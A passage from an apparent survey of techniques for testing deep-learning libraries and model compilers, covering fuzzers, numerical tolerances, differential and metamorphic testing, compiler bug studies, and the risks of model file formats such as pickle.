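Here H_in is the input height, P the padding added at each edge, D the spacing between the filter's elements, K the filter size and S the stride. An input of height 128 with P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1 gives an output of height 126. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such constraints for 13 operators from the documentation.

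As in Centaur, the solver Z3 finds settings that satisfy the constraints but needs help to vary them. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz picks one setting at random and forbids its current value. It also requires the next value to have a different hash, to avoid similar solutions. These constraints accumulate and move the search into new areas. GPU-Fuzz translates every solution into calls to the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, and runs them under compute-sanitizer.

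It found 13 new bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. Developers had confirmed or fixed 12 of them by publication. In five cases, a kernel accessed memory illegally and no error appeared. In a sixth, it silently read outside its buffer, which could cause a crash later. Five others made a GPU library return an error, and the remaining two triggered an assertion on the CPU. The paper's conclusion describes most of the bugs as silent memory errors, but at most six of the bugs it lists fit that description.

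Six of the 13 were in transposed convolutions. In one, PyTorch calculated the number of elements as a 64-bit integer and then copied it into a 32-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above about 2.1 billion. It used the truncated number to decide how many GPU threads to start, and the kernel wrote outside its buffer. Keeping the number in 64 bits throughout or rejecting sizes that do not fit would fix the bug.

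Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole models, in five four-hour runs on PyTorch. NNSmith averaged 296 findings per run, of which 293 were numerical mismatches and none were memory errors. GPU-Fuzz averaged 106, including 26 memory errors. It could not find mismatches, because compute-sanitizer does not check whether the numbers are right. Both averages probably count failing tests rather than distinct bugs, since Li and colleagues list only seven new bugs for PyTorch.

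### Why two correct results can differ

To catch wrong numbers, a tester can run the same calculation in two ways and compare the results. Requiring them to be equal would cause constant false alarms, because computers round after nearly every step. Single-precision numbers, the usual type in machine learning, hold about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. Suppose a program adds 3 to 100,000,000 three times:

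```
one at a time:   100,000,000 + 3  ->  100,000,000   (the same each time)
small ones first:          3 + 3 + 3  =  9
                 100,000,000 + 9  ->  100,000,008
```

The exact answer is 100,000,009. Neither order of addition involves a programming error, and every addition is rounded correctly. A CPU kernel might add the numbers in sequence while a GPU kernel adds many partial sums at once. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee identical results across devices or releases. Even multiplying the same two matrices alone and as part of a batch can give slightly different results.

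The two sums above differ by less than a ten-millionth of their value, which is a harmless rounding difference. But if the program then subtracts 100,000,000, the results are 0 and 8, and the same difference is almost as large as the exact answer, 9.

Some differences between CPU and GPU results are deliberate. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch by default performs convolutions in TF32, a faster format that keeps only the first 10 of the 23 bits that single precision stores for each input's significant digits. Testers should switch TF32 off before comparing convolutions on the CPU and the GPU.

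### Choosing a tolerance

Testers usually accept a result if it satisfies

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors for larger numbers, just as rounding errors grow with the size of the number. The absolute tolerance, atol, is needed near zero, where rtol alone would allow almost no error. The table below lists the documented defaults for the comparison function in PyTorch's *torch.testing*. Its last column shows the error they permit when the expected value is 1,000.

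| Element type | rtol | atol | Permitted error at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.0013 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 16 |

With the 32-bit settings, the two sums of about 100 million pass because the permitted difference is 130. After the subtraction, the results, 0 and 8, fail, so a tester would get a false alarm from two correct programs. The same settings can also hide a bug. If the right answer is 0.000001 and a kernel returns 0.000009, the result is nine times the right answer but passes because the difference is below atol. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, a kernel could make every output 1.5% too large without failing the test.

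A looser tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more bugs. No setting suits every function, and common defaults do not always have a deep justification. In the forum discussion *What is the mathematical terms or idea for torch.isclose?*, a participant explains that the defaults of a related PyTorch function came from NumPy, which had used them since about its first version.

### Comparing devices and libraries

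The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) credits CRADLE as the first approach to focus on finding and locating bugs in deep-learning libraries. In *CRADLE* (2019), Pham, Lutellier and colleagues used Keras, a high-level library that could then run the same model on TensorFlow, Theano or Microsoft's CNTK. They ran 30 trained models on these three backends and compared the outputs.

An image classifier classified a photograph of a petri dish correctly when run on TensorFlow but as an analog clock when run on CNTK. The cause was a misplaced bracket in batch normalisation, an operation that rescales numbers according to their spread. The CNTK version divided by √variance + ε instead of √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

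The correct divisor is √(variance + ε), but the faulty code used √variance + ε. With ε = 0.001 and a variance of 1, these are 1.0005 and 1.001, so the mistake hardly matters. With a variance of 0.0001, they are 0.033 and 0.011, and the faulty result is about three times too large. Crash and memory checks would not have revealed the bug, which developers fixed by moving the bracket to put ε inside the square root.

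Comparing overall accuracy can also miss a bug. The same bug affected a dog-breed classifier, yet the model's accuracy was 29.9% on both TensorFlow and CNTK because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. CRADLE therefore compares classifiers image by image. An output scores 16 points if the correct label ranks first, 8 if second, 4 if third, 2 if fourth, 1 if fifth and 0 if lower. A difference of at least 8 points between two backends counts as an inconsistency. The petri dish image meets this threshold, with 16 points on TensorFlow and 0 on CNTK.

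This rule ignores most rounding errors, since they seldom change the ranking much. It also needs no numerical tolerance, which would have to differ between models. A simple digit classifier had an average confidence of 95% in its first choice, while a model that plays Go had only 60%, so the same small shift is more likely to change the Go model's move.

Pham and colleagues found 104 distinct inconsistencies and traced them to seven bugs. They also found five bugs that caused crashes. Keras's own tests had caught none of the 12. CRADLE helps with the tracing by comparing every layer's intermediate output between backends and highlighting the layers where the difference grows sharply. The researchers still needed one or two hours per bug to group the inconsistencies by hand.

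They reported no false bugs, but later work found that such comparisons can produce many. *Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) tested CRADLE and three successors and found false-positive rates of up to 58%. Many false alarms arose because the libraries were running slightly different models. For example, two libraries may define a setting called momentum in opposite ways, so that 0.9 in one means 0.1 in the other. The paper's tool, Gandalf, uses 15 rules to translate such settings, data layouts and starting weights. Its false-positive rate was 3.1%, and it found 49 new bugs.

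*Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares individual functions from seven libraries. The researchers' tool, XAMT, matches functions by name and purpose, such as PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`, runs each pair on an ordinary input, and keeps only the pairs whose results agree. Of the rejected pairs, 184 ran without an error but gave different results. The researchers examined all 184 and found no convincing bug, only unsuitable matches, different defaults and acceptable rounding differences.

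XAMT then fuzzes the matched functions. It found 72 discrepancies, but only 50 of them without using infinities, NaN or values at the edge of a function's range. In one case, TensorFlow's inverse error function returned infinity for the largest single-precision number below 1, where the correct answer is about 3.83. Developers have confirmed 25 of the 72 reports and fixed 23. Another 41 are still pending, including all 27 for MindSpore.

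A disagreement does not show which library is wrong. Duan and colleagues checked the documentation and, where possible, a numerical reference such as NumPy, rather than treating the majority's answer as proof. The libraries are also not always independent. Keras ran on top of TensorFlow in this experiment, so the two could share a mistake.

The results also show why comparing a CPU with a GPU is not enough. The researchers replayed 50 of their cases on both devices, and none produced a difference. The same wrong formula or missing special case can easily be in both kernels. But XAMT searched only on CPUs, so it could not have found bugs confined to a GPU kernel. FlashFuzz did find inconsistencies between the two devices, so a thorough tester would use both comparisons.

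XAMT accepts differences of up to 0.001, whatever the size of the numbers. When the researchers replayed their 68 non-crashing cases with a limit of 0.01, eight were no longer flagged. With a limit of 0.0001, all 68 were bound to remain, and did, because each had already exceeded 0.001. The replay therefore shows roughly how many bugs a looser tolerance would miss, but not how many false alarms a tighter one would add.

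*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares entire training runs, rather than single functions, to check whether a separate implementation of the same specification learns in the same way.

### Checking gradients

Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Libraries calculate gradients by automatic differentiation, using a derivative that developers wrote for each basic operation. A mistake in a derivative spoils training but doesn't change the predictions a model makes with a given set of weights.

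The calculation has a simple cross-check. PyTorch's `gradcheck` function changes an input by a tiny amount, observes how the output changes, and compares this estimate with the automatic gradient. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, with a step of 0.000001, the estimate is

(3.000001² − 2.999999²) / 0.000002 = 6

which matches the correct derivative, 2x. If a developer had forgotten the 2, the automatic gradient would be 3 and the check would fail.

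Rounding also limits this method. In single precision, the same calculation gives about 5.72, because the two squares are nearly equal and rounding distorts their difference. An older release of PyTorch used this step by default and accepted a relative error of 0.1%, so a correct derivative would have failed the check. Testers should therefore run the check in double precision. They should also avoid points where a function has a sharp corner. At zero, the estimate for ReLU is 0.5 and PyTorch's automatic gradient is 0, but neither value indicates a bug.

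A gradient check compares a function only with its own derivative. If a kernel calculates x³ instead of x², and calculates the derivative as 3x², the check passes.

### Changes that should not matter

A tester can check a function that has no counterpart in another library by changing its input in a way that should leave the result the same or alter it predictably. The rule that connects the two results is called a metamorphic relation. For example, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so a tester can check a sine function at 1 and at π − 1 without knowing the right value for either. The comparison needs a tolerance because a computer cannot store π exactly.

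*EAGLE* (Wang, Lutellier and colleagues, 2022) presents 16 such rules for TensorFlow and PyTorch, covering 1,427 functions. For instance, a model should give the same answers after it is saved and reloaded, and the batch size should not affect its predictions. Another rule, which exposed seven bugs, compares a tensor stored in full with a sparse version that leaves out the zeros.

One example is a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards. TensorFlow accepts the sentences either one after another or grouped by word position, so that all the first words come together. Switching to the second layout and then restoring the original order of the output should not change the result. In TensorFlow 2.1 it did, because the code reversed the order of the sentences instead of the words within them. Developers fixed the bug by making the code choose which dimension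 to reverse according to the layout.

Wang and colleagues found 25 bugs, 13 of them previously unknown. One of their rules requires an optimised function to agree with the original. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) reports 23 new bugs of the general kind that breaks this rule.

Each relation tests only one property, so a sine function that always returned 0 would still satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Testers therefore need several relations for each function and must check that each one is true. A false relation produces false alarms, just as a badly matched pair of libraries does.

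### Which discrepancies developers accept

Even a reproducible discrepancy may not interest the library's maintainers. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied tools that alter an existing model's layers, weights or settings and run the result on several frameworks. They found that developers ignored many of the reported defects or rated them trivial, often because the altered models were very different from anything a user would build.

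To find out what developers care about, Mu and colleagues classified 3,000 high-priority reports from PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore. About 26% concerned crashes, 16% slow execution or poor training results, and 10% wrong or inconsistent outputs. They conclude that developers worry more about performance than about numerical accuracy. The figures only weakly support this, since performance problems may simply be more common.

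The researchers then ran CRADLE and two later tools, LEMON and COMET, on 23 models. CRADLE reported nothing. COMET reported 320 crashes, which were caused by six distinct defects, and developers confirmed three of these. COMET's reports of NaN outputs led to four defects, all of which developers confirmed. None of the three tools found an inconsistency between outputs. This may be partly due to the tolerance, because for the 11 newly added models, a difference between frameworks counted as an inconsistency only if a layer increased it about a thousandfold.

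Across these runs and the tools' original studies, 34 defects were of the high-priority types. Thirteen were faults in how a function handled its parameters, ten were NaN, infinite or otherwise wrong outputs, and only five were inconsistencies between platforms. A NaN where another framework returns an ordinary number is easier to defend as a bug than a difference in the fifth decimal place. But the test itself can also cause a NaN, as often happened when a tool had altered a model so many times that its numbers grew too large, with no fault in the framework.

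The researchers recommend making changes that resemble what developers do in practice, limiting invalid models more strictly, and checking time and memory use as well as outputs. With a modified COMET, they found seven more defects, all of which developers confirmed. One was in MindSpore's tensor-flattening operation, which returned the correct result but ran about 46% slower than PyTorch's.

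## Testing model compilers with generated models

Widely used model compilers (the graph compilers described above) include Apache TVM, PyTorch Inductor (the default backend of `torch.compile`) and ONNX Runtime, which runs models stored in ONNX, a common exchange format. A compiler first imports the graph and checks that it is well formed. It then rewrites the graph in a series of steps called passes, and finally generates code for the device. ONNX Runtime differs in the last step, where it mostly assigns parts of the graph to existing kernels. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines Through Cross-Layer Constraints* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 73 distinct passes in one version of TVM. Some simplify the graph, while others split loops into blocks that fit the chip's memory.

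A mistake in a compiler pass can make a model's output wrong without producing an error message. Mahathevan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recall in *TENSURE* that Anthropic found a miscompilation by XLA had lowered the quality of its model Claude's answers.

Tests of single functions rarely reveal such mistakes, because many passes act only on combinations of operators. Fusion, for example, merges neighbouring operators into one kernel so that the intermediate result doesn't have to travel through memory. Suppose a compiler receives this graph:

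```
a = x + 1
b = relu(a)      # replaces negative numbers with 0
c = a + b
```

Suppose a model computes a = x + 1, b = relu(a) and c = a + b. For x = −3, the correct results are a = −2, b = 0 and c = −2. The compiler fuses the first two operators into a kernel that computes relu(x + 1) and returns only b. That kernel is correct, and so are the addition and ReLU on their own, but the third operator still needs a. If the fusion pass gives it the kernel's output instead, it computes b + b, and c becomes 0. A test with positive numbers misses the bug because a and b are equal. For x = 2, both are 3, so c is 6 either way. Developers could fix this by fusing the two operators only if nothing else uses a, or by making the kernel return both values.

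Other passes use algebraic shortcuts. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, found one in PyTorch Inductor that replaced the sum of a softmax operator's outputs with the constant 1. Mathematically, the outputs add up to 1, but their floating-point sum can be slightly less. When it is, and the next operator rounds down, the uncompiled program returns 0 and the compiled one returns 1. The compiled answer is mathematically exact, but compiling a program should not change its result, and PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug.

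### Building a valid graph

To test these passes, a fuzzer has to generate whole models, and randomly chosen operators seldom fit together. NNSmith (2023), which many later tools build on or use for comparison, adds one operator at a time and uses a constraint solver to keep the graph valid. In outline, this kind of generation works as follows:

1. The generator picks an operator and connects it to tensors already in the graph, leaving their sizes open.
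2. It adds the operator's shape rules to those it has collected. If the solver finds no sizes that satisfy them all, the generator tries another operator.
3. Once the graph is large enough, the solver chooses the sizes.
4. The generator fills the inputs and weights with numbers that avoid undefined results.
5. The fuzzer runs the model with and without optimisation and compares the outputs, allowing for rounding.

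A graph of three operators might produce these rules:

```
Y = X · W     X is (a, b), W is (c, d)    requires b = c;  Y is (a, d)
Z = Y + X     (a, d) must fit (a, b)      requires d = b, or one of them 1
R = log(Z)    accepts any shape           but every value must be above 0

one solution:  a = 2,  b = c = d = 3
```

The solver handles the first two rules but not the third, which concerns values. If an element of Z is negative, its logarithm is NaN both with and without optimisation. Later operators usually propagate the NaN, so the two outputs agree even if an optimisation pass has introduced an error. NNSmith therefore searches for suitable values using gradients, which show how to change the numbers to bring Z above zero. Feng and colleagues use a simpler method, drawing values from a limited range such as −1 to 1 and adding safeguards for operators such as division and the logarithm.

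Comparing a model with its own unoptimised version avoids the false alarms that arise when two libraries define a setting differently, but it still misses mistakes that both versions share.

### From valid graphs to particular optimisations

The next tools differed mainly in the source of their rules. NNSmith's developers wrote operator specifications by hand. NeuRI (2023) reduces this work by inferring the rules from recorded calls, including calls the library rejected. HirGen (2023) generates graphs directly in the compiler's internal representation and uses coverage criteria to vary them. WhiteFox prompts a language model to read the source code of an optimisation, describe what triggers it and write matching programs. It then uses the programs that triggered the optimisation as examples for the next round.

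A valid graph often contains nothing for an optimisation to change. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), NNSmith covered only about 25% of the branches in TVM's optimisation code in 12 hours. WhiteFox targets individual optimisations but sometimes gets their requirements wrong. For a pass that needs an operator that overwrites its input, it proposed an ordinary addition, which creates a new tensor. Fewer than half of its programs were valid.

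Shen and colleagues' tool OATest, first released in November 2025, uses the compiler developers' tests, each of which contains a graph written to trigger a certain pass. It runs these tests, records the graph each pass receives and cuts out the relevant operators as a pattern. This produced 942 patterns for TVM and 2,116 for ONNX Runtime. OATest then inserts a pattern at a random point in a graph generated by NNSmith.

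The inserted operators need inputs of the right type and shape, and only 5% of the combined graphs were valid without repair. OATest first looks for a suitable tensor in the surrounding graph. If it finds none, it converts an unsuitable one. For example, a pattern may need a tensor of 32-bit integers with shape (4, 4, 5) when the graph has one of floating-point numbers with shape (2, 32). OATest pads the 64 numbers to 80, reshapes them and changes their type.

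One bug shows why combining developers' tests with NNSmith graphs helps. A TVM pass that plans memory reuse crashed if a certain allocation appeared inside a dataflow block, a section of the program that TVM marks as free of side effects. The allocation came from the developers' test and the block from the NNSmith graph, and neither input had both. The developers changed the pass to handle such blocks.

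In two weeks OATest found 56 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 42 and fixed 24. In a separate comparison of five 12-hour runs per compiler, it found 42 bugs, while NNSmith found five and WhiteFox four. Two versions of a simpler tool, which gave the developers' tests to a language model and asked for more, found six and seven. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to WhiteFox, because Shen and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 model that analyses the source code with a smaller open one, although they report that the smaller model reproduced WhiteFox's original results. They tested their idea more directly with a version of OATest that took its patterns from tests unrelated to optimisation. This version found only ten bugs, so most of the gain came from the choice of patterns.

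### Faults that arise before there is a graph

NNSmith and OATest start from a graph, but PyTorch users write Python, so the compiler's frontend, TorchDynamo, has to extract the graph from their program. It simulates the program one instruction at a time and records the tensor operations. When it reaches code it cannot handle, it ends the graph there (a "graph break") and leaves that code to ordinary Python. It also generates guards, which are conditions that must hold before PyTorch can reuse the compiled code, such as "this input has three dimensions".

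Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, classified 123 TorchDynamo bugs from reports that developers had closed with a fix. They used language models for a first analysis and checked the results by hand.

| Task of the frontend | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Simulating Python instructions | 57 |
| Handling graph breaks | 24 |
| Replaying side effects, such as changes to global variables | 23 |
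| Generating guards | 19 |

The faults were concentrated in Python features that have little to do with tensors. User-defined classes were involved in 32 bugs, and containers such as lists and dictionaries in 16. The most common root cause, behind 24 bugs, was mishandling the program's context, such as its exception handlers or global variables. In one case, the compiled program ignored a programmer's definition of equality when evaluating `!=` and returned the wrong answer. A generator that only combines standard operators would never produce such a program.

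Of the 123 bugs, 88 caused crashes, 28 gave inconsistent results and seven caused timeouts. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, since users are less likely to notice and report them. The study covers only the frontend, so it cannot show whether the frontend has more bugs than the rest of the compiler.

Many fixes addressed only the reported case. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 the root causes and asked for ten new test programs for each, 170 in all. On PyTorch 2.10, 23 of them exposed new bugs, and developers confirmed 15. Three of the 23 involved exception handlers that the compiled program ignored, and the patch for the first did not fix the other two.

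### Bugs that need more than one call

A missing guard often causes no error until the second call. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch bug involving two functions with the same code structure, one that adds its inputs and one that multiplies them. A program calls the first with 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9. It then calls the second with the same numbers and gets 9 instead of 18, because PyTorch reuses the code compiled for the addition. Either call would succeed on its own, so a fuzzer that makes only one call per test can't find the bug.

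Ge and colleagues studied 26 public reports of this kind. In 17 cases, the compiler reused code whose conditions no longer held. In the other nine, the code was still usable, but later calls used outdated values or structures.

The tool Rondo (October 2026) tests sequences of calls. It can change an input's shape or type, update a weight, switch between training and evaluation, or repeat an earlier call. It favours sequences that cause rare compiler behaviour. An event seen *c* times before adds 1/(1 + *c*) to a sequence's score, so a new event adds ten times as much as one seen nine times.

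Rondo runs each sequence without compilation, with compilation but a reset before every call, and with compiled code kept throughout. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight *w*. The program calls it with input 3 while *w* is 2, changes *w* to 4 and calls it again with 3. The correct second result is 12. If only the run that keeps its compiled code returns 6, old code is the likely cause. Rondo confirms this by repeating the last call with and without the old code while keeping *w* at 4. Deleting the earlier steps would not be a fair test, because it would also undo the change to *w*, and 6 would then be correct.

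Rondo found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. Ge and colleagues reported 39 bugs, of which developers confirmed 35 and fixed 18. On a fixed set of about 50,000 test cases, checking only for crashes identified 31 failing cases, while the full set of checks identified 539 with four false alarms.

The evidence that Rondo searches better than other tools is weaker. Rondo covered 14.9% of the lines in the Python part of PyTorch's compiler, against 14.1% to 14.2% for NNSmith, OATest and two other methods. Its lead was much larger on a measure of how behaviour changes from one call to the next, but Ge and colleagues designed that measure, and NNSmith and OATest scored zero on it. The paper did not compare how many bugs each tool found.

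### Sparse tensors

Some compilers specialise in sparse tensors, which consist mostly of zeros. Storing only the nonzero values and their positions saves a lot of memory, but the compiler must then generate loops that find matching positions in several tensors. These loops depend on the storage format, which NNSmith's graphs do not specify.

Mahathevan and colleagues' Tensure fuzzes such compilers with single formulas like A(i,j) = B(i,k) · C(k,j), which describes matrix multiplication. Every index on the left must also appear on the right, and an index must have the same size wherever it appears. A generator that used only the grammar of these formulas produced valid ones about 3.3% of the time, whereas Tensure builds its formulas to follow these rules.

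Tensure checks results by swapping the factors or storing a tensor in another format, neither of which should change the answer beyond rounding. This exposed a bug in the compiler TACO. The generated code tracked its position in the output with a counter but set it to zero only once, before the outer loop, so each later pass continued from where the previous one had ended. Resetting the counter at the start of each pass fixes the code.

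In six hours, Tensure generated about 267,000 test cases for TACO. TACO rejected 236,000 of them, many probably because they were valid formulas in notation it does not support. About 65% of the remaining cases failed: 14,400 crashed or did not compile, and 5,758 gave wrong results. Nobody has determined how many bugs caused these failures. TACO is a research prototype that its developers no longer maintain, so its failure rate is weak evidence about compilers in current use. Finch, a newer compiler, was much slower and completed only 1,619 cases, with 57 crashes and no wrong results.

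### Limits set by the hardware

A model can satisfy every shape rule and still be impossible to run on a particular chip. GeneSys, a compiler for a specialised accelerator, accepted a model with a tensor of shape (1, 16, 10048934087, 22145136773) and then crashed while trying to reserve memory for that tensor. It should have rejected the model with an error message.

Qiu and colleagues' XCheck (June 2026) accounts for such limits. It extracts rules from the ONNX documentation, the compiler's source code and the hardware specification. For GeneSys, one rule requires a tensor's size (the number of elements times the bits per element) to fit within the chip's 25.6 billion bits of memory. XCheck found 987 rules that each connect at least two of the model, the compiler and the hardware.

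For each test, XCheck picks one rule and builds a graph of up to five operators around it. The graph either obeys all the rules or breaks only the chosen one, so that an unrelated error doesn't stop the test early. XCheck favors rules whose tests get far into the compiler by picking the rule with the lowest score. Each rule's score starts at 1, and each test of the rule that completes *p* passes adds 1/*p*. A test that completes 20 passes adds only 0.05, so XCheck soon picks that rule again. On TVM, 96% of tests reached code generation with this scoring, compared with 88% when rules were chosen at random.

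XCheck found 36 issues in TVM, GeneSys and ONNX-MLIR, another compiler for ONNX models. NeuRI, HirGen and two other fuzzers, DeepREL and GenCoG, together found 10 of them. However, eight of the 26 they missed came from deliberately invalid models, which these four tools never generate, and Qiu and colleagues ran each tool only once per compiler, for four hours. In one of the eight, TVM accepted a model that reads index 5 of a five-element tensor, where the last valid index is 4, and generated code that reads outside the tensor. A missing check of this kind matters more for security than most compiler bugs, because whoever created a downloaded model chooses the index.

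Many of the issues had little to do with hardware, including sixteen that arose because a compiler mishandled an attribute or data type that ONNX allows. For example, if a model omits the order in which to transpose a tensor's dimensions, the compiler should reverse them. For a 6 × 3 tensor, GeneSys reversed their sizes, 6 and 3, instead of their positions, 0 and 1, and then looked for a dimension that did not exist.

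XCheck exposed a bug in GeneSys that makes it fail on any graph with an Identity operator, which returns its input unchanged. XCheck often uses this operator to make its graphs larger, so the bug stopped 35% of its tests on GeneSys. None of the models with an Identity operator reached code generation, compared with 34% of the others.

### Keeping known bugs from using up the search

Feng and colleagues measured how often a fuzzer rediscovers the same bugs. They used NeuRI to generate 10,000 programs for each of three compilers and traced every crash to its cause.

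| Compiler | Crash reports | Distinct bugs | Reports from the commonest bug | Chance that two reports share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM | 127 | 4 | 82 | 46.8% |
| PyTorch Inductor | 49 | 3 | 40 | 67.7% |
| ONNX Runtime | 276 | 2 | 272 | 97.1% |

On TVM, this is an average of about 32 reports per bug, but the average understates the repetition, because most reports belong to the commonest bug. If a developer picks a report at random, the expected number of reports with the same cause, including that one, is

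(82² + 23² + 19² + 3²) / 127 = 60

Each program that triggers a known bug again requires a compilation and a run, and someone then has to recognise the bug as a repeat. Crash deduplication removes only some of the work of recognising repeats. Coverage guidance does not solve the problem either, since a program that triggers an old bug may also reach new code and be kept for that reason.

Feng and colleagues' tool Reprise (October 2026) avoids known bugs while it builds the graph. For each bug, a person reduces the failing program to its essentials and writes a pattern. The pattern for the softmax bug described earlier requires a softmax, a sum over the same dimension and a rounding-down operator, each feeding the next. The input must be 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the dimension must have at least two elements, because the softmax of a single number is exactly 1. Some patterns also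 describe the rest of the graph. One bug occurs only if the input is a constant, because the compiler then does the calculation in advance.

Reprise checks each new operator before adding it:

1. The generator proposes an operator with its settings and input shapes.
2. If the operator doesn't complete a known pattern, Reprise adds it to the graph.
3. If it does, Reprise discards only this operator and keeps the rest of the graph. It rules out the same combination of features at this position and tries again, perhaps with the same operator in another shape.
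4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Reprise accepts the last proposal anyway, so that generation never gets stuck.

Writing a pattern took a median of 30 minutes. A pattern that is too broad would block harmless programs, so Feng and colleagues tested each pattern on a separate set of programs. They narrowed any pattern that matched a program that compiled and ran correctly, and discarded it if it still had false matches after ten rounds.

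With the patterns, crash reports from 10,000 programs fell from 254 to 25 on TVM and from 594 to 37 on PyTorch Inductor. Nearly all the reduction came from one very common bug in each compiler. A less common TVM bug still caused 25 crashes, down from 36, despite four patterns written for it. Some bugs can be triggered in many ways, and Feng and colleagues needed 11 patterns to describe another bug.

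These figures come from one run per configuration, and the patterns describe the same bugs that the researchers then counted. They show that Reprise can suppress known bugs, but not that it finds more new ones. On TVM, the number of distinct bugs fell from three to one with the patterns. The patterns were meant to suppress one of the two missing bugs. The other had appeared only twice without the patterns, and a bug that rare would be absent from about 13.5% of runs by chance. But its operators are similar to those of a suppressed bug, so the patterns may have hidden it.

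Suppression had almost no effect on coverage. In 30-minute runs, Reprise executed between 1% and 18% fewer tests than the same generator without patterns, but the number of branches covered differed by less than 0.2%. The comparison with NeuRI was mixed:

| Compiler | Branches covered, Reprise / NeuRI | Difference | Tests run, Reprise / NeuRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVM | 87,228 / 82,889 | +5.2% | 1,540 / 554 |
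| PyTorch Inductor | 51,031 / 55,089 | −7.4% | 4,280 / 3,899 |
| ONNX Runtime | 28,605 / 32,838 | −12.9% | 30,135 / 71,935 |

Since the patterns barely changed coverage, these differences must come mainly from the generators. Reprise ran almost three times as many tests as NeuRI on TVM, which probably explains its lead there. On PyTorch Inductor, Reprise also ran more tests but covered less, so its graphs were probably less varied. Reprise has only 86 operators and no constraint solver, and it calculates shapes only from input to output. If a later operator needs a tensor of shape (1, 1024), for instance, Reprise cannot work backwards to an input of shape (1, 32, 32) that would produce it.

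Reprise found 25 new bugs in the three compilers. Developers fixed seven and confirmed another 12. Feng and colleagues did not count how many bugs the same generator would have found without patterns. They had planned to add the patterns to NeuRI, but NeuRI can build graphs backwards, from outputs to inputs, and their matching method does not support this.

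## What can go wrong when a model file is loaded

The compiler tests above start from a graph that the fuzzer built, but most users download a model as a file. Loading it can go wrong in three ways. The format may allow the file to contain code, which the loader runs by design. The loader may have a bug that malformed data triggers, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Or the file may contain data that the loader never reads, or that two programs interpret differently, so a virus scanner may approve the file without examining what the user's program will load.

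Fuzzing is best at finding bugs triggered by malformed data. It can also expose differences in how programs handle the same file, if the oracle checks for them. If a format allows files to contain code, running that code is not a bug, so a fuzzer can test only the restrictions developers have placed on running it.

### What the formats store

| Format | What a file stores | How a loader reads it |
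|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Executes the instructions one after another |
| Safetensors | Names, types, shapes and positions of tensors, then their raw numbers | Reads the header, then copies the numbers |
| GGUF | Metadata, a table of tensors, then the weights | Reads the tables, then the byte ranges they specify |
| ONNX | A graph of operators with its weights | Rebuilds the graph from a limited set of known operators |
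| Keras (`.keras`) | A ZIP archive with a description of the layers and the weights | Looks up each layer's class by name and creates the layer |

Safetensors is the simplest of these formats. Hugging Face, which runs the largest hub for sharing models, released it in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. The header is written in JSON, a common text format, and an entry looks like this:

```
"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}
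```

A 2 × 3 tensor has six numbers of four bytes each, so the loader copies the first 24 bytes of the data section. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that the offsets also let a program read the header alone and fetch single tensors as needed. The file does not contain the model's architecture, so the user has to get that from a library or the model's author.

GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses, separates metadata from weights in a similar way. Its metadata usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives.

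Pickle is still common, but its share depends on which models one counts. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models evidently use pickle much less, but the lower figure leaves out the older models that people still download.

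The counts for the other formats are rougher. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports more than 700,000 safetensors models as of 2025. GGUF use is growing quickly. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories by late November, about 7% of the total.

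### Formats that can run code

When Python saves an object as a pickle, the object's class can specify how to rebuild it. Kellas and colleagues give an example along these lines:

```python
class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.filename,))
```

Python writes the name of the function `read_weights` and its argument into the file. When it loads the file, it imports the function and calls it with that argument. Almost any object can be saved this way, but the format does not limit which functions a file may name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the user's computer. This does not require a bug in the loader, and a fuzzer that watched for crashes would not detect the attack.

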